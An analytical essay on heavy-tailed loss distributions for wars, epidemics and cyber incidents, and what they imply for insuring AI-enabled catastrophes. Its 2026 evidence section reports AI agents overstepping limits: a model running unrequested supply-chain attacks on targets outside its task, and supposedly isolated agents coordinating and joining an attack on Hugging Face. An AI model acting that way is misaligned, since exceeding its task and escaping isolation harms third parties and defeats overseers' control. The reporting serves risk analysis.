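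They also call the $200 billion an "upper bound", but their curve implies that losses will exceed it about once in two centuries. At a tail index of 0.74, about 30% of the events above $200 billion would also exceed $1 trillion. With no maximum loss, the expected loss is infinite.

The average loss is surprisingly small if event size has a maximum. The table below uses a tail index of 0.74 and one event of at least $2 billion every 4.2 years, and ignores events larger than the size in the first column.

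| Largest event counted | Return period of that size | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 35 years | $1.5 billion |
| $200 billion | 127 years | $3.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 420 years | $5.5 billion |
| $3.5 trillion | 1,050 years | $8.1 billion |

Johansmeyer puts the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion in his article and at $635.8 billion in his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026). By either figure, the expected cyber loss is a small fraction of the disaster losses the world economy already absorbs. This supports Henderson and colleagues' conclusion, even though their exponent implies an infinite mean. That conclusion is weaker if the tail index for dollar losses is 0.50. A $200 billion event would then occur every 42 years, and the expected loss would be about $19 billion a year if the largest possible loss is $3.5 trillion.

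Insurers are in a different position from the whole economy. A reinsurer with enough capital to cover its share of a $200 billion event could still face an event five times as large, and pooling risks does not help when many policyholders have losses at once.

The paper does not give its authors' affiliations. John Wingate, one of the six, is chief technology officer of Envelop Risk, and The Org's *Anton Solomko, PhD* lists Solomko as the firm's lead catastrophe modeller. Envelop Risk is an underwriting firm that specialises in reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for their own losses. It works with outside investors, so it has an interest in persuading those investors that cyber catastrophes are manageable.

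The paper's acknowledgements also name two other Envelop executives and Johansmeyer, who researches how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance. The claims study and the list of 24 events are therefore not fully independent of each other. This doesn't make the fit wrong, but outsiders cannot check it without the claims.

### Scenarios

Before the claims study, estimates of losses from an extreme cyber event came mainly from scenarios. An analyst imagines an attack, decides which systems fail and for how long, and adds up the lost output. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eling, Elvedi and Falco, which applied one economic model to six extreme scenarios and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The model traces how a stoppage in one industry reduces output in the industries that depend on it. With the claims study's exponent, a loss as large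 as the worst of the six would occur about every 35 years.

Johansmeyer describes two far larger scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London commissioned. In the first, from 2015, a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. He gives such figures little credence because there is so little historical data behind them. The same objection applies to the upper end of the claims curve, which has no events in that range either.

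Much of the spread comes from assumptions about recovery, which can change a loss estimate tenfold, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. Henderson and colleagues think people's reactions may also keep real losses below their curve. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had not been infected shut down their computers as news of the damage spread. Such reactions would bend the curve downward for the largest events, as a cut-off does, but their paper does not model them.

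Scenarios for insurers count only insured losses, so their estimates are lower. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reports estimates by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube for the US cyber insurance industry. The estimates are $14.3 billion for a long outage at a major cloud provider, $19 billion for data theft from a large email provider and more than $22 billion for a large-scale loss of data. If more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured, as Eling and colleagues' source estimates, a $200 billion event would cost insurers less than $20 billion, which is similar to these scenarios.

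## Why the estimates differ

The table lists the tail indices for wars, epidemics and cyber incidents. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For generalized Pareto (GPD) fits, the interval is calculated for ξ and then inverted. CSN stands for the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Data set | Unit | Period | Tail events | Estimator | Tail index | 95% interval | Includes one? |
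|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman) | Battle deaths per 10,000 people | 1816–1980 | 70 | CSN | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | Yes |
| Interstate wars (Cederman) | Battle deaths | 1820–1997 | – | Line on log axes | 0.41 | – | – |
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | Battle deaths | 1823–2003 | 51 | CSN | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.67 | No |
| 565 conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | All deaths | 60–2015 | 331 | GPD | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 | No |
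| The same, rescaled | Deaths at 2015 population | 60–2015 | – | GPD | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.75 | No |
| Single events, Yemen and Syria | Deaths | 2023–2025 | – | CSN | 1.48 to 2.50 | Lowest: 1.28 to 1.66 | No, all above |
| 72 epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | Deaths | 429 BC–2020 | 25 | GPD | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.66 | Yes |
| The same (Corral) | Deaths | 429 BC–2020 | 43 | Hill | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 | No |
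| Epidemics since 1600 (Marani and colleagues) | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 1600–1945 | 151 | GPD | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.98 | No |
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | Records | 2000–2008 | – | Power law | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9, if ±0.1 is a standard error | No |
| Data breaches (Wheatley and colleagues) | Records | 2007–2015 | 619 | Power law | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.55 | No |
| Data breaches (Edwards and colleagues) | Records | 2005–2015 | 2,253 | Log-normal | No single value | – | Finite mean |
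| Bank operational losses (Moscadelli) | Money | – | – | – | 0.7 to 1.2 in eight business lines | – | Two of eight clearly below |
| Cyber losses (Eling and Wirfs) | Dollars | – | – | GPD | 0.6 to 0.7 | – | – |
| Cyber losses (Malavasi and colleagues) | Dollars | 2008–2020 | Varies | Hill | Mostly below 0.5 | – | – |
| Cybercrime complaints (Dacorogna and colleagues) | Money | – | – | GPD tail | Above one | – | – |
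| 24 cyber catastrophes (Johansmeyer's list) | Dollars | 1998–2026 | 24 | Hill | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | No |
| Shared cyber events (Henderson and colleagues) | Weighted victims | 2020–2024 | – | CSN | 0.74 | Roughly 0.35 to 1.13 | Yes |

Only three of the intervals include a tail index of one, and most of the others lie wholly below it. But these intervals measure just sampling error, and they depend on the fitted curve having the right form and the list of events being representative.

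### Sampling error

The standard error of a Hill estimate α is about α/√k, where k is the number of tail events, so the estimate is at least two standard errors below one only if k is at least (2α/(1 − α))². For a GPD estimate, k must be at least (2(1 + α)/(1 − α))².

| Estimated tail index | Events needed, Hill | Events needed, GPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 324 | 1,444 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 324 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 129 |
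| 0.6 | 9 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 |

(With 1.96 standard errors instead of two, the 324 in the first row becomes 312.)

Small samples can also lead to an estimate that implies an infinite mean by chance. Suppose the true index is 1.2, so the mean is finite. With 25 events, Hill's formula gives an estimate of one or less about 16% of the time, and a GPD fit does so about a third of the time. With 100 events, Hill's formula does so only about 3% of the time.

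The 25 largest epidemics are in this position, but the larger data sets are not. If the true index for the 565 conflicts were one, the GPD estimate from 331 of them would be 4.5 standard errors off. For the 619 data breaches, the gap is 12 standard errors. Chance seldom explains an index near 0.6 estimated from hundreds of events, so the disagreement over those data sets must have another source.

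### Thresholds and estimators

The choice of estimator hardly matters when data follow a power law exactly. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020) reports simulations with a true index of 0.5. In four samples of 1,000 values, maximum likelihood was off by 1.3% to 5.0% and a least-squares fit by 0.4% to 8.6%. The largest error gave an estimate of 0.46.

*Regression estimators for the tail index* (2020) compared a weighted least-squares method with Hill's formula and two other estimators, using 1,000 simulated samples of 5,000 values for each case. The weighted least-squares method did better than the other three, including on samples whose tails only approach a power law. But Hill's formula used only the top 200 values of each sample, so part of the gap may come from the data it discarded.

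Catalogues of catastrophes are short. *Tails and probabilities for extreme outliers* (2018) covers samples of up to 100 values from a Fréchet distribution, which follows a power law only at large sizes. With an index of 0.5, Hill's formula and three related estimators converged too slowly to be useful. One estimator seemed unbiased, but it assumes a Fréchet distribution. It is therefore of limited use for wars or data breaches, whose true distributions are unknown.

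The GPD is also hard to fit to short lists. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) reports that maximum likelihood can break down in small samples because the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum. One proposed substitute matches the sample's mean and variance to those of the distribution, which cannot work if the distribution has no finite mean. When Peters and colleagues tried a method of moments on dollar losses from cyber incidents, it failed in all 20 industry groups.

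For the 668 losses in the information sector, the other seven methods gave tail indices from 0.05 to 0.26, although the maximum-likelihood value of 0.09 has a standard error of only about 0.004. Most of these methods fit a Pareto distribution that starts at the smallest loss, which in this sector was $1. A Pareto distribution that starts at $1 with an index of 0.09 would put about 90 of the 668 losses above $5 billion, the largest loss on record.

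One method estimates the tail index α from the quartiles alone. In a Pareto distribution, the upper quartile is 3^(1/α) times the lower one, so quartiles of $5,290 and $1 million give α = ln 3/ln 189, or about 0.21. The sizes of losses above $1 million do not affect this estimate. Such an index describes ordinary losses and is not evidence about the mean.

The usual protection is a high threshold. Chen and Wang cite a rule of thumb that the tail should be the top 1% to 5% of the data. But 5% is only five of the interstate wars, four of the 72 epidemics and 28 of the 565 conflicts. With 28 conflicts, a GPD with the same shape of 1.50 would have a standard error of 0.47, so its interval would include one. The interval from the 331 conflicts excludes one because the threshold is low enough to keep that many in the fit.

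Hill estimates drift upward as the threshold rises, both for Johansmeyer's list and for the 72 epidemics. The GPD is more robust to the choice of threshold because it allows for a bend near it. The GPD fitted to epidemics since 1600 kept about the same parameters over a 40-fold range of thresholds. No other estimate in the table has been shown to be stable over as wide a range.

### Missing, rounded and record events

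A tail looks heavier when small events are missing from the data. For example, if the true index is exactly one and a list includes every event above ten times the threshold but only half the smaller ones, Hill's formula gives 0.83. If the list includes only a fifth of the smaller ones, the formula gives 0.60.

Gaps of that size are plausible for ancient wars, medieval epidemics and small data breaches, but not for wars between states since 1823. Using the GPD reduces the distortion somewhat because it can fit a shortage of small events as a bend, but the fit does not show whether the bend is real or comes from a gap in the records.

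Rounding matters much less. Rounding a toll to one significant figure changes its logarithm by at most about 0.4, and the errors go in both directions, so they mostly cancel in the average.

Removing one or two of the largest events also changes the estimates only slightly. Without the Black Death, the Hill estimate for the 25 largest epidemics rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Removing the two costliest computer worms from Johansmeyer's 24 events raises the estimate from 0.50 to about 0.56.

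Doubtful figures for the largest losses can affect the estimate differently when there are several of them. When Peters and colleagues trimmed the largest losses in finance and administrative services, any trimming raised the tail index above one. In information, professional services and public administration, the index mostly stayed below one, though the result changed with the settings.

An analyst who trims figures that look unreliable may be removing bad data or the events that determine the mean, and cannot tell which from the data.

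### The unit counted

Some estimates in the table differ because they measure different things. The index is 0.53 for whole wars and about 1.5 to 2.5 for single events within wars, and both can be right. *Hypothetical Control of Fatal Quarrel Variability* cites Bohorquez and colleagues, who found density exponents of 1.8 for conventional wars and 2.5 for global terrorism. The corresponding tail indices are 0.8 and 1.5, so only the index for conventional wars implies an infinite mean.

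Counting by year instead of by event should not change the index. If a typical year has m independent events, the chance that the year's total exceeds a very large x is roughly m times the chance that a single event does, because a huge total nearly always comes mostly from one event. The factor m changes the constant in the tail but not the exponent.

Adjusting death tolls for population only lowers the index for the 565 conflicts from 0.67 to 0.63, even though it multiplies some of the oldest tolls by more than 30. Adjusting for both population and duration, as Marani and colleagues did for epidemics, could raise the index if deadlier epidemics last longer.

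Converting breach sizes from records to dollars can also move the tail index from below one to above it, or the reverse, depending on how fast costs grow with the number of records. An insurer counting dollars and a privacy regulator counting records could therefore study the same breaches and reasonably disagree about whether the mean is finite.

### The model family

All the indices below one come from fitting a power law, or a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) whose tail approaches one. The tests did not rule out a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, for interstate wars, epidemics or shared cyber events. For data breaches, the log-normal fitted the full list better than any other distribution tested.

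Fitting a GPD instead of using Hill's formula can still suggest an infinite mean when the true mean is finite. The log-normal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches has a finite mean, but the GPD that matches its slope and curvature has a shape ξ of about 1.9 just above 70,000 records and about 1.3 just above a million. Both values imply an infinite mean. The shape comes close to one only at around ten million records, and few breaches are that large.

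The largest event on each list is a rough check on the fitted power law, because a fit with too heavy a tail will predict events larger than any that happened.

| Data set | Largest event | Events at least that large, according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | Second World War, 16.6 million battle deaths | 0.8 |
| 565 conflicts, raw deaths | Second World War, 73 million deaths | 2.9 |
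| 72 epidemics, GPD | Black Death, 137.5 million deaths | 1.0 |
| Epidemics since 1600 | 1918 flu | 1.4 |

A good fit should give a figure near one, and three of the four do. If the fit for the 565 conflicts is right, the chance of seeing nothing deadlier than the Second World War is about 5%. That is mild evidence that the tail bends downward at the top, as expected, since no ancient war could kill more people than were alive.

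The check can mislead, though. In 2015 it gave evidence against the power law for data breaches, but much larger breaches disclosed within the next two years reversed that result.

### Ranking the causes

The choice of model family has the most effect on whether the mean appears infinite, because different families can give different answers for the same data. The completeness of the record comes second. Gaps can lower an index of one to 0.6, and selective reporting can do the same to an index above one. The choice of threshold and estimator comes third, since it can change an index by a factor of two but has usually left it below one. Sampling error is decisive only for the shortest lists, and rounding and individual record-breaking events have little effect.

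By these standards, wars between states provide the strongest evidence for an index below one. Historians are unlikely to have missed a war with more than 7,061 battle deaths since 1823, the interval lies well below one, and the fit roughly matches the largest war. The model family remains uncertain because 51 wars are too few to decide it.

With 565 conflicts, the war estimate has a smaller sampling error, but the record behind it is weaker. The index depends on a low threshold, the list has large gaps before 1500, and the fit overshoots for the largest conflicts. The estimate for conflicts since 1500, about 0.7, avoids the worst gaps and deserves more weight than the headline figure.

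The list of 72 epidemics is short and patchy, and its index depends on the estimator. The list since 1600 is longer, more complete and less sensitive to the choice of estimator, but its interval ends only just below one. If a fair number of the 105 epidemics without a recorded death toll were somewhat above the threshold, the true tail would be lighter than estimated and the interval would probably include one.

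Estimates for data breaches disagree the most, even though they use the largest samples. Sampling error explains almost none of the disagreement, so more data of the same kind would not resolve it. The estimates differ because they use different model families and make different assumptions about how many small breaches went unreported.

Selection is the main problem with estimates for dollar losses, because few incidents have a public dollar figure and nobody knows how the chance of having one grows with the size of the loss. The French police complaints, which involve smaller victims, gave a finite mean. For the shared cyber events, five years of claims leave a wide interval around the tail index, and a log-normal fits slightly better than a power law.

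### Averages from a wide log-normal

Even if the log-normal were right everywhere and every mean were finite, averages would be of little use because these log-normals are so wide. The standard deviation of the logarithm is about 3.0 for dollar losses from malicious incidents, 3.3 for malicious data breaches and 3.6 for epidemics.

The table shows how this affects an average. The third and fourth columns give the share of the true mean that comes from all but the largest 1% and 0.1% of events, respectively. The last column gives the number of events needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 10% of the mean.

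| s | Mean divided by median | Share from events up to the one-in-100 size | Share from events up to the one-in-1,000 size | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 91% | 98% | 170 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 63% | 86% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 90 | 25% | 54% | 810,000 |
| 3.5 | 457 | 12% | 34% | 21 million |

For a log-normal with s = 3, the average of a hundred events will usually be less than half the true mean. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1 is similar, since events below the one-in-100 size contribute 34% of its mean and those below the one-in-1,000 size contribute 47%. An average calculated from a hundred losses could therefore be badly wrong whether the losses follow a log-normal or a Pareto distribution, and whether the mean of the Pareto is finite or infinite. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, titles a section "The Lognormal is Neither Thin Nor Fat Tailed",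 which is a fair description of the problem.

Much of the argument over whether α is above or below one therefore matters less than its participants suggest. In either case, the average of past events is a poor guide for insurers setting premiums and for governments budgeting for epidemics.

The choice of curve does matter for events far beyond the record. Among breaches of more than 50,000 records, one of more than ten million is about twice as likely under the power law that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to breaches as under the log-normal for malicious breaches. One of more than three billion, the size of Yahoo's, is about 50 times as likely.

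## What the three records imply for AI-enabled catastrophes

An AI system could help someone build a pathogen or break into computer networks, or help push two states into war. Tail index estimates from past wars, epidemics and cyber incidents are mostly at or below one. Applying these estimates to losses from AI-enabled catastrophes means assuming that whatever made past events large will also determine the size of events that AI helps to cause.

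The assumption that past tail indices still apply is more plausible for some uses of AI than for others. If someone uses an AI model to design a virus, the number of deaths still depends on how people infect one another and how quickly governments respond. AI has then changed who can start an epidemic but not how it grows, so the tail index from past epidemics should carry over. If AI-written malware adapts itself to each network it enters, AI has also changed how an attack grows, and an index from older attacks may no longer apply.

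### Past catastrophes as a reference class

The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* comes closest to making this argument with data. It uses past catastrophes as a reference class, a set of events from which to infer the probability of a new kind of event. The class contains 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters.

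The essay concludes that an event can reach global size either by starting out large, as a change in climate does, or by growing, as pathogens do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating people. AI systems can copy themselves and learn to coordinate, so the essay counts AI among the possible causes of future catastrophes. It does not infer a tail index for AI.

The essay's numbers imply a tail index for the reference class. Since 1500, events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred at a rate of 0.02 a year, and the essay puts the rate for 10% at 0.002. Events ten times as large are therefore ten times as rare, which gives a tail index of one. Between 0.1% and 1%, the rate falls only from 0.08 to 0.02, which gives an index of 0.6. The index rises with size, as it did for the 72 epidemics, and the reason could again be that small events are missing from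 the record. Only 11 events since 1500 reached the 1% level, so an index of one has a standard error of about 0.3.

### Extrapolating to extinction

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, used Cederman's tail index of 0.41 for war deaths to extrapolate to human extinction. He tried two rules for what happens when the fitted curve reaches the size of the world population.

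Under the hard rule, a war whose severity on the curve equals or exceeds the world population kills everybody. This gave a chance of roughly one in a thousand a year. Under the soft rule, people differ in how well they can survive, and the death toll D follows from the severity S and the population T:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A war with severity S equal to T then kills half of humanity. Killing everyone takes a severity of about T², which is billions of times greater. The chance of that fell to less than one in three million a year.

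The table shows how much the result of a similar calculation depends on the tail index. It assumes a population of 8 billion and uses Clauset's rate of 51 wars above 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years. The three indices roughly span his 95% interval.

| Tail index | Yearly chance of extinction, hard rule | Yearly chance of extinction, soft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 12 million |
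| 0.53 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.67 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 170 billion |

Under the hard rule, varying the tail index changes the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of almost 40. The choice of rule changes it by a factor of more than 10,000 in every row, and there are no data to guide that choice, because the world population is nearly 500 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War. These are therefore poor estimates of the risk of extinction.

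Hanson acknowledged that the indices apply only within the range of the data and that others dispute the power-law form, which he used as a reference case. He concluded more firmly that if damage has an index below one, most expected deaths come from the largest events, so a society that pays to prevent small wars should pay far more to prevent enormous ones. He did not discuss AI, and applying his numbers to it means assuming that they transfer as well as extrapolating beyond the data.

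A heavy tail can also come from having limited data. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that when people must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a finite number of observations, they should use a distribution with a power-law tail even if the true one is thin-tailed. Under his "dismal theorem", if they are also risk-averse and nothing limits how bad the outcome can be, there is no limit to how much they should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

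The theorem seems to fit AI well, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the spread. Weitzman stopped the sum at a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the value people place on avoiding death. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is 1% of today's level, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. But he conceded that the result depends heavily on this value, for which he had only rough guesses. Corral found the same difficulty with the shadow mean. Nordhaus (2010) stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion.

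### What AI could change

AI could change four parts of a fitted power law: the number of tail events a year, their typical size, the tail index and the largest possible loss. The table starts from one tail event a year, a tail index of 0.8 and a maximum loss of a million times the threshold, then changes one part at a time.

| Change | Events per century above 100 times the threshold | Events per century above 10,000 times the threshold | Expected loss per year, in multiples of the threshold |
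|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.06 | 59 |
| Twice as many events | 5.0 | 0.13 | 119 |
| Every loss doubles | 4.4 | 0.11 | 102 |
| Index falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 6.3 | 0.40 | 375 |
| Maximum rises tenfold | 2.5 | 0.06 | 96 |

Doubling the number of events doubles the chance of a large one at every size. Doubling every loss multiplies that chance by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lowering the index from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the share of events above 100 times the threshold from 2.5% to 6.3%. The effect grows with size, and events above 10,000 times the threshold become more than six times as common.

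Most published arguments about AI concern the number of events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes Karnofsky's argument that most people who want to use a biological weapon do not know how to make one, and that AI could teach them. This would lead to more attempts, but it would not by itself make each epidemic larger.

In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), misbehaviour also affects only the rate of incidents. Several firms rely on the same software service, and a misbehaving AI agent can disrupt it for all of them. If incidents arrive at rate λX, where X is the total amount of misbehaviour, and a share s of them spread to all the firms, the probability of a common loss is 1 − e^(−sλX). The loss is the same size however many such incidents occur, so the model has no tail to estimate.

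The concentration of companies on a few AI models could affect the size of events, and perhaps the tail index. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few AI models, so a defect in one model could harm all the companies using it at once. If the number of companies using each model varies enormously, the number of victims per defect will too. Differences in company size might explain the index of 0.7 for breached records in the same way.

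*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that incidents per unit of AI use may be falling while the largest losses from single incidents may be rising. The total number of incidents can still grow if use grows faster than the incident rate falls.

A change in the tail index would take the longest to notice. Estimating an index of 0.6 from 36 new tail events gives a standard error of 0.6/√36, or 0.1, which is just enough to separate 0.6 from 0.8 by two standard errors. By comparison, a doubled event rate would differ from the old rate by two standard errors after eight events in a period when four were expected.

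| Record | Average gap between tail events | Time in which four events are expected | Time to collect 36 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars above 7,061 battle deaths | 3.5 years | 14 years | 128 years |
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths, 1485–2000 | 29 years | 114 years | 1,030 years |
| Cyber catastrophes above $800 million | 1.2 years | 5 years | 42 years |

These times assume the historical rate, and a higher rate would shorten them. The count of 36 also assumes that the old index is known exactly. If the 0.8 was estimated from 51 wars, its standard error would be 0.11, and no number of new wars could establish the difference at two standard errors.

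### Evidence from 2026

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach many organisations through software they share, so they are a likely source of large shared events. The test does not show how much damage a real attack would do.

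In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Coordination on that scale is new, but a catalogue of cyber events would list the incident as one attack on one organisation.

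The one randomised trial of AI help for novices doing laboratory biology found no significant improvement in what they could do. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result exists for the stronger models of 2026. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues also describe an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans.

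There seems to be no comparable test for war, where the effect of AI depends on decisions by governments and armies.

The tests measure what AI systems or their users can do, which bears mainly on how many events to expect. They do not provide a tail index, because estimating one requires a list of losses with enough large ones to fit a curve.

### The missing fit to AI losses

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for losses from AI incidents. CSIS reports that the Stanford AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from the year before, but the count does not measure the size of each loss.

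CSIS also gives four dollar figures to show how widely losses vary. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Hill's formula, with the smallest figure as the threshold, gives an index of about 0.08, far below almost every estimate for wars, epidemics or cyber losses. The estimate is meaningless because CSIS chose the examples for their range. The four cases also have little in common. CSIS describes them all as cases of a system confidently generating false content, which does not fit a copyright settlement.

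*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, does not estimate claim rates from cyber records, though they are an obvious substitute. It uses 10,037 public cyber incidents only to check whether its categories of loss occur in practice. All but one fall into at least one category, which suggests that the categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. Henderson and colleagues' study of claims, the nearest thing to a fit for shared digital failures, covers ordinary cyber events from 2020 to 2024.

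*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In its model, some property of an AI system, such as the computing power behind it, varies at random, and harm begins only when that property passes a critical value. Beyond that value, the loss grows as the distance past it, raised to the power b.

If the distance has a power-law tail with index κ, the loss has a tail index of κ/b, by the same conversion as from breached records to cost. In Perrier's main example, the harmful state grows as the square root of the distance. If the loss is proportional to that state, b is one half and the loss has an index of 2κ, so its tail is lighter than the distance's. If the distance has a normal or exponential distribution, the loss has no power-law tail. The argument therefore derives the unknown distribution of losses from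 the distribution of some property of AI systems, which is also unknown, and Perrier has no data on either.

### Objections to the transfer

The processes behind the records may change, and some already have. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts nine large famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, a decline probably due to better food production and storage. It is still unclear whether the process behind wars has changed since 1945.

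The essay replies that historical rates help to show what is new. Many technologies have appeared since 1500, and none has directly caused a catastrophe on the scale the essay considers, so novelty alone is no reason to expect one. This is a good argument for starting from the historical rate, but it gives less support to a particular tail index, because a few dozen past events cannot show that a new technology has left the index unchanged.

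AI may also help defenders. A defence that shrinks every loss by the same proportion would leave the index unchanged, since the index depends only on the ratios between losses. To make the tail lighter, a defence has to stop large events more effectively than small ones. Very fast vaccines might do this, because once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, large outbreaks become exponentially rare. Software that isolates infected computers could do the same for malware. But many organisations buy the same defences, and a faulty one can make many of them fail at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

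The most serious objection is that AI may fail in ways that appear in none of the three records. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues use Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of expecting nothing worse than the worst past event. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet, and a tail index describes only the first group.

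If ordinary events keep a tail index of 0.8, and AI adds a new kind of event that is a tenth as common and has an index of 0.6, the ratio of new to old events above x times the threshold is 0.1 · x^0.2. The new kind therefore becomes more common only above 100,000 times the threshold, which for interstate wars would be about 700 million deaths. If the new events have a lighter tail than the old ones, the old ones still determine the tail index of the total.

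New kinds of failure can therefore make the tail heavier but not lighter, and the old record still gives a minimum frequency for large losses. This holds only if AI does not also prevent many of the old events. The example also assumes that new events are rare and share the old threshold. If a new kind of failure were usually global from the start, there would be no small events from which to estimate an index.

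### Insurers and scenarios

Insurers have mostly responded by withdrawing. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

CSIS does not cite an infinite mean among its reasons that AI is hard to insure. It relies on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard criteria for insurability outright. CSIS's detailed account lists these as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's inability to see how a customer uses AI, though its summary lists loss frequency instead of the average loss. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental problem. Insurers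 also worry about shared failures. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that they cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control extreme risks, and that pooling policies would then stop working. It does not estimate a tail index. Since policy limits keep the expected payout finite, shared failures are probably a greater obstacle for insurers than heavy tails.

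Since there is no record of AI catastrophes, some scholars propose using scenarios instead. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to copy a yearly exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

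The insurers estimate the size of a loss but not its probability, so the exercise alone cannot give a tail index. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate both for each scenario. However, its mathematical model assumes that the average loss is finite and that the loss distribution has a moment-generating function, which, on the usual definition, neither a power law nor a log-normal has. The model therefore excludes the distributions that best describe past wars, epidemics and cyber losses, although *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the tails of AI losses are unknown.

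*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. An AI developer would pay investors a yearly return, and the investors would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. Because investors cannot lose more than they put in, they need to know how often the disaster will occur but not its average size, so the bond could be priced even if that average were infinite.

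Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a return of 10% to 14%. They estimated the 2% without any record of such disasters. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, less than the cost of any of the 24 cyber catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list. Reti and Weil call this amount a starting point and suggest that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

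### Who should pay

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes holding AI developers liable in the same way as operators of nuclear power plants. Developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm even without proof of negligence, but only up to a limit, and they would have to buy insurance for it. Victims or the government would bear the losses above the limit, and if the tail index is below one, those losses could make up most of the expected harm.

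CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for large shared losses, also based on the nuclear system. It notes that the nuclear law is a limited guide for AI because it covers only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. Private insurers refused to cover nuclear plants without a federal backstop in the 1950s, and many stopped offering terrorism cover in Britain in the early 1990s.

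Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns against making AI companies strictly liable for all the injuries they cause. Many injured people already have insurance, such as health cover, and companies would charge them for a second layer through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave the public worse off unless it made AI much safer. The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries. In a catastrophe, losses could exhaust both layers of insurance, so too little cover would be a bigger problem than paying for it twice.
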